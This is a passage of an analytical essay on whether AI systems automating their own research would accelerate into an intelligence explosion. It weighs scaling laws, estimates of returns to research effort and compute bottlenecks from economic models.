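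Human research records also combine fishing-out with the burden of knowledge, which makes β look higher, and with improvements in researchers' tools, which make it look lower. Nintil asks why the difficulty of research should grow faster than the power of the tools. The particle physics laboratory CERN is far more complex than the Curies' laboratory, but its builders also had computers and better materials. The data from Bloom and colleagues suggest that, so far, better tools have not made up for the greater difficulty. But in all of these records, people still had to do most of the thinking, even with better tools.

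## Scaling laws and exponential inputs for linear gains

Deep learning allows a cleaner test of diminishing returns than the history of chips or medicine, because researchers can train the same kind of model with increasing computing power and measure how much it improves. The results fit scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. Companies have spent enormous sums on larger models because the improvement is predictable. But the same formulas describe steeply diminishing returns, and some critics think they confirm that self-improvement would soon slow down.

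### Two scaling laws for language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. The geometric average of these probabilities is about 5 percent at a loss of 3 and about 14 percent at a loss of 2.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. If researchers choose the model's size well and have enough data, the loss L falls as a small power of the computing power C:

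L ∝ C^(−0.050)

The exponent is 0.076 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data, when nothing else limits the model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

With an exponent of 0.05, the computing power needed rises as the 20th power of the factor by which the loss falls. Cutting the loss by 10 percent takes about 8 times as much computing power (1/0.9^20), and halving it takes about a million times as much (2^20).

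Kaplan and colleagues knew that this trend had to end. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss can't fall to zero. Their formulas for computing power and data also contradicted each other beyond a certain scale, which they put at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI used about 20 times that many operations to train GPT-4, by Toby Ord's figures.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the law after training more than 400 models. They added a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove. They also found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later discovered that the software behind one of the 2022 estimates had stopped before finding the best fit. Using 240 data points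 reconstructed from a chart, they obtained this formula for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Accounting for the loss floor changes the calculation a great deal. If developers divide computing power C well between model size and training data, the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.18).

| Reduction | Computing power needed, total loss (2020 law) | Computing power needed, loss above the floor (2024 fit) |
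|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 315 times | 5 times |
| 50% | about a million times | about 50 times |
| 90% | 10^20 times | about 400,000 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 2024 formula gives it a loss of 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. Fifty times as much computing power would halve that gap but reduce the total loss by only 4 percent. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, since even a small decrease in it could be a large improvement in quality.

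### The sceptical reading

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord argues that the scaling laws show scaling to be poor but predictable. He says computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed grew as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. The later law looks even worse to him, because its curve flattens as the loss approaches the floor. He adds that GPT-3 was a visible improvement on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each took about 70 times as much computing power as the one before. In his view, people would be disappointed in most other areas of life if 70 times the resources brought only a visible improvement.

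Ord considers AI's progress per year impressive, but not its progress per unit of resources. Developers achieved that yearly progress by increasing the computing power used for their largest models about fourfold every year.

Edward Felten had applied a similar observation directly to self-improvement. In *Singularity Skepticism 2*, a January 2018 post on Princeton's CITP Blog, he asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, where exponential improvements in computers and algorithms had raised ratings only linearly for more than 30 years. Exponential increases in a machine's intelligence would then bring only linear increases in its skill as a designer, and the rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

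dI/dt ∝ log I

Intelligence would grow with time T like T log T, barely faster than linear. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 10 and takes a year to reach 20. It would need about 330 years to reach a thousand times its starting intelligence, compared with ten years if it kept doubling every year. In Jones's terms, with λ set to 1, Felten's assumption implies that β is well above 1 and rises towards 2.

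The mathematics is right, but chess ratings don't measure design skill, so they can't establish the assumption. Felten acknowledged that "we can't know for sure" whether machine design resembles chess, though he found it very plausible. He concluded that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design would not resemble chess.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found the same pattern outside games. They collected records of performance and computing power for five tasks.

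| Task | Average gain with ten times the computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 |

Two examples show why some of these tasks need so much computing power. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Doubling a weather model's resolution in each of three dimensions requires eight times as much computation.

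The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues found usable figures for only five protein-folding programs among roughly 200 papers. They planned to study four oil companies but had good enough data only for BP, and they adjusted that result for wells getting harder to find. Some of the gains also came from programmers changing their algorithms to make use of better computers, so the returns to computing power alone are probably lower than those in the table.

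Thorstad uses these results to support his claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. If he is right, exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing power. He adds that most versions of the scaling laws don't give even the proportional returns Chalmers needs. He invites anyone who thinks these measures are poor guides to intelligence to propose others that show consistent exponential growth, but writes that nobody has yet proposed a plausible one.

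### The same progress on different scales

The main problem with this argument is that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, counting a draw as half a win, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by about four. If ten times the computing power adds a fixed number of rating points, it therefore multiplies performance, measured in odds, by a fixed factor.

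The same is true of progress over time. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, so their odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every 3.2 years. The history Felten described as linear is therefore also exponential when measured by those odds. Felten reported in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that some readers had made this objection.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the ratings and got an exponent of 0.05 for both chess and Go. The exponent means very little, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. An improvement from 2000 to 2242 is a gain of 12 percent. Adding 10,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction about a game, but it would make the same improvement a gain of only 2 percent.

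Other measures, such as a score with a maximum of 100, can't grow exponentially however good the programs get. The linear trend can't continue forever either. The average error of the three-day forecasts was 3 degrees in 2017, so if it falls by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase, nine more increases would bring it to zero.

Loss is also a logarithm, so the same improvement can be described in different ways. In one of Ord's examples, a million times as much computing power cut the loss from 6 to 3. This can be described as halving the error, but it also raised the average probability of the right token from about 0.25 percent to 5 percent, a factor of 20. That is still a poor return on a millionfold increase in computing power.

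More importantly, small changes in loss can accompany large changes in a model's abilities. Training Chinchilla took about as much computing power as training Gopher, an earlier model that was four times as large but was trained on less text. The 2024 formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 1.3 percent below Gopher's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvements in loss may hide qualitative changes in capability.

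How large recent AI progress looks depends on the scale used to measure it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4, at roughly 150 compared with 126.

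The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares Epoch's chart, a shallow straight line that suggests steady progress, with METR's chart of time horizons, which curves upwards. Both can be right, because the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. Treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability would also have the strange implication that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

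The same progress can be made to look as though it is slowing down. Ord has argued that AI agents do worse on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises this argument among his other work on scaling. If he is right, each time horizon corresponds to a certain reliability per minute.

| Time horizon | Doublings so far | Chance of getting through one minute without failing |
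|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 98.85% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 99.42% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 99.71% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 99.86% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 99.93% |

If each row takes the same time to reach, the first column grows exponentially, the second grows linearly and the third levels off. Improvements that look tiny in the third column can still matter, since going from 99.86 to 99.93 percent lets an agent finish tasks twice as long.

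METR's horizon is a reasonable answer to Thorstad's request for a measure that grows exponentially, and it allows a rough comparison with the scaling laws. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. Ord cites Epoch's estimate that effective compute, which includes better algorithms, was growing about 12-fold a year. On those figures, the horizon grew in proportion to effective compute raised to the power of 0.48, so a tenfold increase in effective compute would triple the horizon. The exponent is approximate because the two estimates cover different periods. Returns still diminish on this scale, but far less steeply than an exponent of 0.05 suggests.

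None of this shows that there will be an explosion, and steady exponential growth in METR's time horizon isn't one. Neither proponents nor sceptics can just choose the chart that suits them. A sudden bend in a trend is better evidence than the trend's overall shape, because the bend remains under a smooth change of scale. The relevant measure for self-improvement is how much AI research a system can do, and Elo, loss and time horizon don't measure that directly.

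### Scaling laws with better algorithms

A scaling law predicts how a model improves when developers add resources and keep their methods the same. In a self-improvement loop, however, AI systems would change the methods.

Chinchilla is a small example of a rise in the software level, A. Its developers improved on Gopher without using more computing power, by training a smaller model on more text. According to the 2024 formula, a model with Chinchilla's proportions could match Gopher's loss with about half the computing power. Chinchilla is also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needs about a quarter of the computation to process each token, and the same chips can run roughly four copies of it for every copy of Gopher.

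Ord anticipates this reply. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, by his figures to about a third every year, but they don't change the shape of the curve. If each improvement took exponentially more computing power before, it still does, only with a smaller constant in the formula. Computer scientists similarly see little progress in repeatedly lowering the constant of an algorithm that still takes exponential time.

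That is a fair criticism of an algorithm for solving ever larger problems. But the software level, and with it the size of the AI workforce, depends on such a constant. Lowering that constant enlarges the workforce even if the exponent in the scaling law stays the same and no individual system improves.

The exponent matters much more if progress depends on making each researcher smarter. If developers triple their training efficiency and use the gain to train a better model, the loss above the floor falls by only about 18 percent. It is unknown how much this improves research ability. Yudkowsky believed that better minds matter far more than additional ones, so poor scaling should worry him more than it worries someone who expects an intelligence explosion to come from millions of copies.

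The exponent might also improve. Ord notes that people learn to think without reading an entire internet of text, which shows that much more efficient ways of learning exist. If someone discovered one, developers could apply it with all the computing power they already have. But the scaling laws don't show how much research that discovery would take or whether AI systems could do it.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

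Besides training larger models on more text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for correct answers. They also let models use more computation for each answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published charts showing that the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose steadily with both the computing power used for training and the computing power used for answering.

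Ord points out that the horizontal axes of both charts are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computing power as the one before. He has since warned that such charts, which have become common, can be highly misleading. A preview version of OpenAI's later o3 model illustrates how much computing power a model can use. It wrote about as much text as the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that Ord said his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes.

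Suppose each tenfold increase in thinking time raises the chance of solving a certain kind of problem by 20 percentage points. Going from 20 to 80 percent then takes a thousand times as much computation. With the same resources, developers could briefly attempt a thousand different such problems and expect to solve 200. They would usually do better to spread their computing power over many problems than to concentrate it on one.

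An AI researcher that does better work by thinking a hundred times as long also takes up a hundred times as many chips, so a fixed number of chips can run only a hundredth as many such researchers. Longer thinking therefore raises the amount of AI work developers can get from those chips only if the better work is worth more than the work of the copies it replaces.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that logarithmic returns will probably limit the widespread use of the affected models, but may matter less if a single query costing $100,000 can solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. The author isn't sure how often this happens. AI research seems to be an area where such an expensive query could be worthwhile, since developers need to find a better training method only once and can then use it in every later model.

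Thresholds can also work against continued acceleration. In a later post on Freedom to Tinker, Felten modelled a task whose value changes mainly within one interval of performance. An AI might become very useful for some part of research as it crosses that interval, but further improvement at the task would then be worth little. Felten conceded that results would probably be somewhat better than his model predicts, for instance because a better solution to one task may make others easier. A self-improvement loop would need many such connections between tasks, or a steady supply of new tasks.

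### What a scaling law can test

Scaling laws are good evidence against one simple version of an explosion, in which developers keep their methods fixed and AI improves ever faster just because they add more chips. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the 2024 formula implies that the loss above the floor halves about every 2.8 years, and that interval doesn't get shorter.

It would get shorter only if the supply of computing power grew faster and faster. Better models could help pay for this. Each halving takes about 50 times as much computing power, so at a constant price of computing, a model's earnings would have to rise at least 50-fold with each halving to cover the cost. Ord thinks it is entirely possible that financial returns grow this quickly, because AI that could replace a large share of human labour would be enormously valuable. Even then, he expects scaling to stop when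 companies run short of electricity, chip factories or training data. He considers whether scaling could last long enough to produce AI systems that can improve their own algorithms. He compares that process to an escalator that carries them up some number of floors before it ends.

A scaling law can't measure r, the returns to research effort, because the experiments behind it don't vary the amount of research. Two fields could have the same scaling law even if r is above 1 in one and below 1 in the other. To tell them apart, one would have to record how much research went into making the algorithms more efficient.

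## Measured returns to AI research effort

To estimate r, researchers need to know how quickly better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a fixed result, and how quickly research effort grew in the same field over the same period. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown exponentially for a while, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

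Suppose that six years ago, training a model to recognise images with a given accuracy took 64 days on a certain computer, and that better algorithms have cut this to one day. Efficiency has doubled six times. Meanwhile, the number of researchers in the field has grown from 1,000 to 16,000, which is four doublings, so r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of researchers, is 6/4, or 1.5. Because r is above 1, a fully automated loop with the same r would speed up.

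Simple division can go badly wrong, though. If a field kept the same 1,000 researchers for six years and made any progress at all, the ratio would be infinite, even if progress was slowing sharply. More careful methods fit Jones's equation to the whole history of a field to see how progress responded to changes in effort. They need far more data, which few fields have.

### Estimates for five kinds of software

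Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computing power, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the equation to the full history gives only 0.83.

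For the other four kinds of software, they knew only the average rate of progress over the whole period. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, and combined these data with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. Those assumptions alone gave r a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.

| Software | Growth in efficiency | r by simple division | r by the fuller method | Range |
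|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

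The ranges are 90 percent intervals, except for chess. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated a 95 percent interval for chess from the published standard error. The reinforcement learning figures measure how much less practice a system needs, not how much less computing power. Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

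Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the estimate for satisfiability solvers has a range entirely above 1. The evidence for the solvers' rate of progress is thin. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware.

They also estimated r from Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy and got about 0.25. But research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that, for separating λ from β, 66 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations. By the usual statistical standard, they couldn't rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. It would be strange if research had no effect, but anyone who cites the economy's low r as evidence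 against an intelligence explosion is relying more on the assumption that it has one than on the data.

### From measurements to a judgement about r

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson used these software estimates to defend the strong version of the singularity hypothesis in *Rebooting the Singularity*. A reader of their draft pointed out that it gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, where the fuller method gives 1.08, and that it started the range for computer vision at 0.082 instead of 0.82. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged the misplaced decimal point but said the 1.51 was deliberate. He had meant to use simple division throughout because he thought it less vulnerable to errors from the choice of model. Simple division gives 1.66 for reinforcement learning, so the draft's figure of 1.58 was also wrong.

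None of these corrections moves a central estimate across the threshold of 1, but the choice of method does for chess. Erdil and colleagues recommend the fuller method even when data are scarce, because simple division depends on the same equation and adds its own errors. Their chess result supports this recommendation.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, started from the same estimates and added a rough one for algorithms in general. On large problems, the typical family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year. They estimated that research effort grew about 7 percent a year, because between 1970 and 2014 the number of programming jobs in the United States rose about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They advise taking this with "an especially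 large grain of salt", which is warranted because most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

They then adjusted the measured values of r upwards. Training efficiency figures leave out improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning or better tools, which they thought might raise r by up to a factor of two. The figures also miss new capabilities, which might plausibly double r again. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments.

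If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last at r = 0.5 and about 30 percent less time at r = 2. The final range therefore includes both a quick fizzle and an explosion, though Eth and Davidson consider an explosion at least decently likely. Their adjustments matter as much as the data, because each can change r by a factor of about two, more than enough to move the computer vision estimate across 1.

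Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They note that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on Epoch's 2024 estimates. The agreement between the two papers therefore does not independently confirm that r is above 1.

### Estimates for language models

Language models matter most here because they are the systems most likely to do the research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models by counting papers on natural language processing. Tadepalli lists the result as 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. The same approach gave 1.26 for computer vision, with a range from 0.73 to 2.09.

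Counting the papers in one field leaves out ideas that come from others. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses shortcuts between layers called residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Adding every vision paper to the count wouldn't solve the problem, because many of them have nothing to do with language.

Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Over those years, training efficiency for language models grew about 3-fold a year, OpenAI's staff 2.3-fold and its spending on computing power 3.7-fold. If staff were the only input, r would be about 1.3. But Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. With the inputs weighted that way, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r is 0.96.

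The same record of progress puts r above or below 1 depending on whether computing power counts as part of the research effort. If the supply of chips is fixed, the case for recursive self-improvement weakens further, because two-thirds of the research input stops growing. In a standard economic formula that gives each input a constant share, every estimate of r must then be divided by three, which lowers even the 1.89 for language models to 0.63. Whether this correction is right depends on how well extra research labour can replace experiments.

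In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use the uncorrected values of r. They suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9, and that nothing else limits progress. The pace of progress would then rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. If Ho and Whitfill's correction applies, the same measurements imply that progress would slow down.

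Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, focuses on the computing power needed to run a model, because this determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. He estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff grow by a factor of 2.4. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

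Most earlier models start from full automation, but Tadepalli asks whether AI takes over research tasks fast enough to keep the remaining human work from holding back progress. He estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. He gets 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, on a scale where anything above 1 is fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

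### How fast algorithms improve

Much of the disagreement about r comes from differing estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24 percent for all his other inputs together. In the 20 percent of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, an explosion never occurs, while in the 20 percent with the fastest, one occurs 85 percent of the time.

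In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year (interval 1.8 to 5.3). Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of openly available models to infer how fast the computing power needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions had fallen. Tadepalli reports their result as equivalent to 3.2-fold a year. In December 2025, Epoch put algorithmic progress at about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50, while MIRI's Technical Governance Team put it at 16- to 60-fold.

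The table shows the r that each rate would imply if research staff grew 2.4-fold a year and nothing else counted as research input.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.1 (0.5 to 2.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 1.2 (0.7 to 1.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
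| Epoch, December 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.1 (0 to 4.5) |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, December 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 3.2 to 4.8 |

The last column illustrates how sensitive r is. Its values shouldn't be read as five estimates of r, because the studies cover different periods, and some measure the efficiency of training while others measure the efficiency of running a finished model. Results also vary between tasks. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI studies in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every four months for Go, and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though the last two covered short periods. The compute needed to pass a narrow test can fall a lot while performance on broader tests improves slowly.

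Efficiency gains may also depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on the origin of algorithmic progress. If a new design saves no computing power on a small model but 90% on a large one, measured efficiency rises tenfold as companies build larger models, even if researchers discover nothing else. This part of the growth would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

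Eth and Davidson also worry that each increase in computing power may have given researchers a new supply of easy improvements, because nobody had yet looked for them at that scale. With fixed hardware, AI researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, so β might be higher than the historical data suggest.

### What the researcher counts leave out

Errors in measuring research effort can make estimates of r too high or too low. Tadepalli's calculation treats every employee as equally productive. If new hires lowered average productivity by 10 percent a year, his estimate would rise from 1.07 to about 1.22, because real effort would have grown more slowly than headcount. The estimate would fall if companies were hiring better researchers over time. Ho and Whitfill think leaving out universities probably makes r look too low, since academic research has grown more slowly than research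 at AI companies.

AI assistance has the opposite effect. If AI systems now do part of the research, a count of human staff misses some of the growth in labour, so people get credit for progress they didn't make alone. Chan and colleagues say that a better estimate needs data on how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. This matters more for data from 2025 and 2026 than for the older figures, since AI systems now write most of the code at some leading companies.

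The choice of fields may also favour proponents. Researchers can estimate r only where somebody has tracked efficiency for years, which is more likely in fields known for progress. Eth and Davidson cite a broad study of algorithms in which close to half of the algorithm families saw essentially no improvement on large problems over several decades. AI research has clearly done better, but research on a future kind of AI might not.

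Even a perfect measurement of r would only describe past returns. Future returns may be lower because AI developers have already made some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding a better balance between model size and data. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. They see no particular reason to expect those limits to be just above the human level. That is fair, but r could fall below 1 long before software reaches them.

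### Whether copies of one AI count as extra researchers

Applying these estimates to a self-improvement loop also requires the disputed assumption that twice as many copies of an AI do twice as much research. In the Forum exchange about copying the engineer Ava, the sceptical commenter also pointed to OpenAI's charts, in which accuracy rises only slowly with the computing power a model uses. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could work on many questions at once, rather than all trying to answer one question more accurately.

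That works for research that divides easily, such as testing a thousand small changes to a training method. The commenter doubted that it works for coming up with good ideas, and asked whether five instances of ChatGPT would produce a research proposal five times as good. Tadepalli similarly objects that Jones's equation implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, quantity can make up for quality within a single task, but copying an AI that can't do a task at all doesn't help with that task.

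Ho and Whitfill write that unlimited copies of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. Even unlimited copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative equation by the economist Philip Trammell in which the current state of software limits how much additional researchers can contribute at any one time. This equation is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

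We can't tell from the historical record how much parallel work helps. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues could only place λ between 0.29 and 6.0, though their range for r was much narrower. λ might even be higher for AI copies than for people, because the copies may coordinate better.

Duplicated research matters less the further r is above 1. If r is 1.89, the highest estimate for language models, the loop still accelerates as long as doubling the number of copies produces at least 1.44 times as much useful research. At Tadepalli's 1.07, doubling the copies has to produce at least 1.91 times as much, so even a small amount of duplicated thinking would prevent an explosion.

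## Bottlenecks in computing power and unautomated work

Even if copies of an AI researcher never duplicated one another's work, the parts of research they can't speed up could limit overall progress. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI can speed up 90 of them. The project would take 19 hours if AI did that part ten times faster, and just over 10 hours if AI did it a thousand times faster. Because the other 10 hours remain, the whole project can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI gets.

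Amdahl's law says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can run. Thorstad, who credits Aghion, Jones and Jones with the point, argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement. He gives the example of speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components. The maximum overall speedup is tenfold only if those components take up nine-tenths of the running time. He expects bottlenecks in software because researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that some may already be close to the best achievable. Better hardware requires mining, manufacturing and large amounts of energy, and he finds it implausible that AI could make all the processes involved thousands of times more efficient overnight.

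Even a tenfold speed-up wouldn't last if improvements kept getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, once the software level has risen a hundredfold, the next doubling takes ten times as much work as the first. That cancels the speed-up, and progress keeps slowing from there.

Aghion, Jones and Jones built the same idea into a growth model in which output depends on many tasks. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. If plenty of one task can't make up for a lack of another, automating only some of the tasks raises output only up to a limit. The tasks that resist automation also come to account for most of the total cost. In the example above, the unautomated work takes up 10 percent of the project's time at first, 53 percent once AI does the rest ten times faster, and 99 percent at a thousand times faster.

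An explosion is still possible in the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Aghion, Jones and Jones with working out when automation could lead to accelerating or even explosive growth. The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. If the unautomated share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit rises from ten to a hundred. If AI took over half of the remaining work every two years, the limit would double every two years, which is fast but isn't an explosion. An explosion requires AI to take over the remaining work faster and faster, or to take over all of it.

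Tadepalli estimated that AI takes over 60 percent of the remaining human work with each doubling of METR's time horizon. If so, the strict rule implies that the limit rises 2.5-fold each time. His own model is less strict, because more work on one task can partly make up for less work on another. Chan and colleagues also think fast enough automation could overcome this bottleneck, but they point out nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

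### How easily labour can replace computing power

Full automation would remove the human bottleneck but not the need for computing power. Automated researchers would still test their ideas by training models, and a million of them sharing today's chips could each run very few experiments. They might make up for this by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more computing power per worker.

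A standard formula combines labour L and computing power K, here with equal weights:

research effort = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If both inputs start at 1 and K stays there, then at σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 / (1 + 1/L). Multiplying labour (L) by ten raises research effort to 2/1.1, or about 1.8 times its starting level, and as labour grows without limit, research effort approaches 2 times that level. Research effort has a ceiling of 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) for any σ below 1, and no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

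| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

The rows differ far less after a tenfold increase in labour than after a millionfold one, so a company that doubles its staff learns little about what would happen with a million AI researchers.

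*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) states that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) is no higher than 1 in today's economy, and that the scarcer of the two limits output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) discusses the same problem for AI research. It reports economic estimates that correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap AI progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Writers at Epoch had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that, if AI research were similar, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

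The ceiling isn't the only problem, because computing power can stop the loop from accelerating long before research gets near it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ changes the threshold for r, with the supply of chips fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the loop eventually accelerates if r is above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill used this case when they divided r by three.
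- If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough to keep the loop accelerating, because labour's share shrinks towards zero as labour becomes abundant. Acceleration would last only if β were below zero, meaning that improvements got easier to find. A fixed human workforce could then produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

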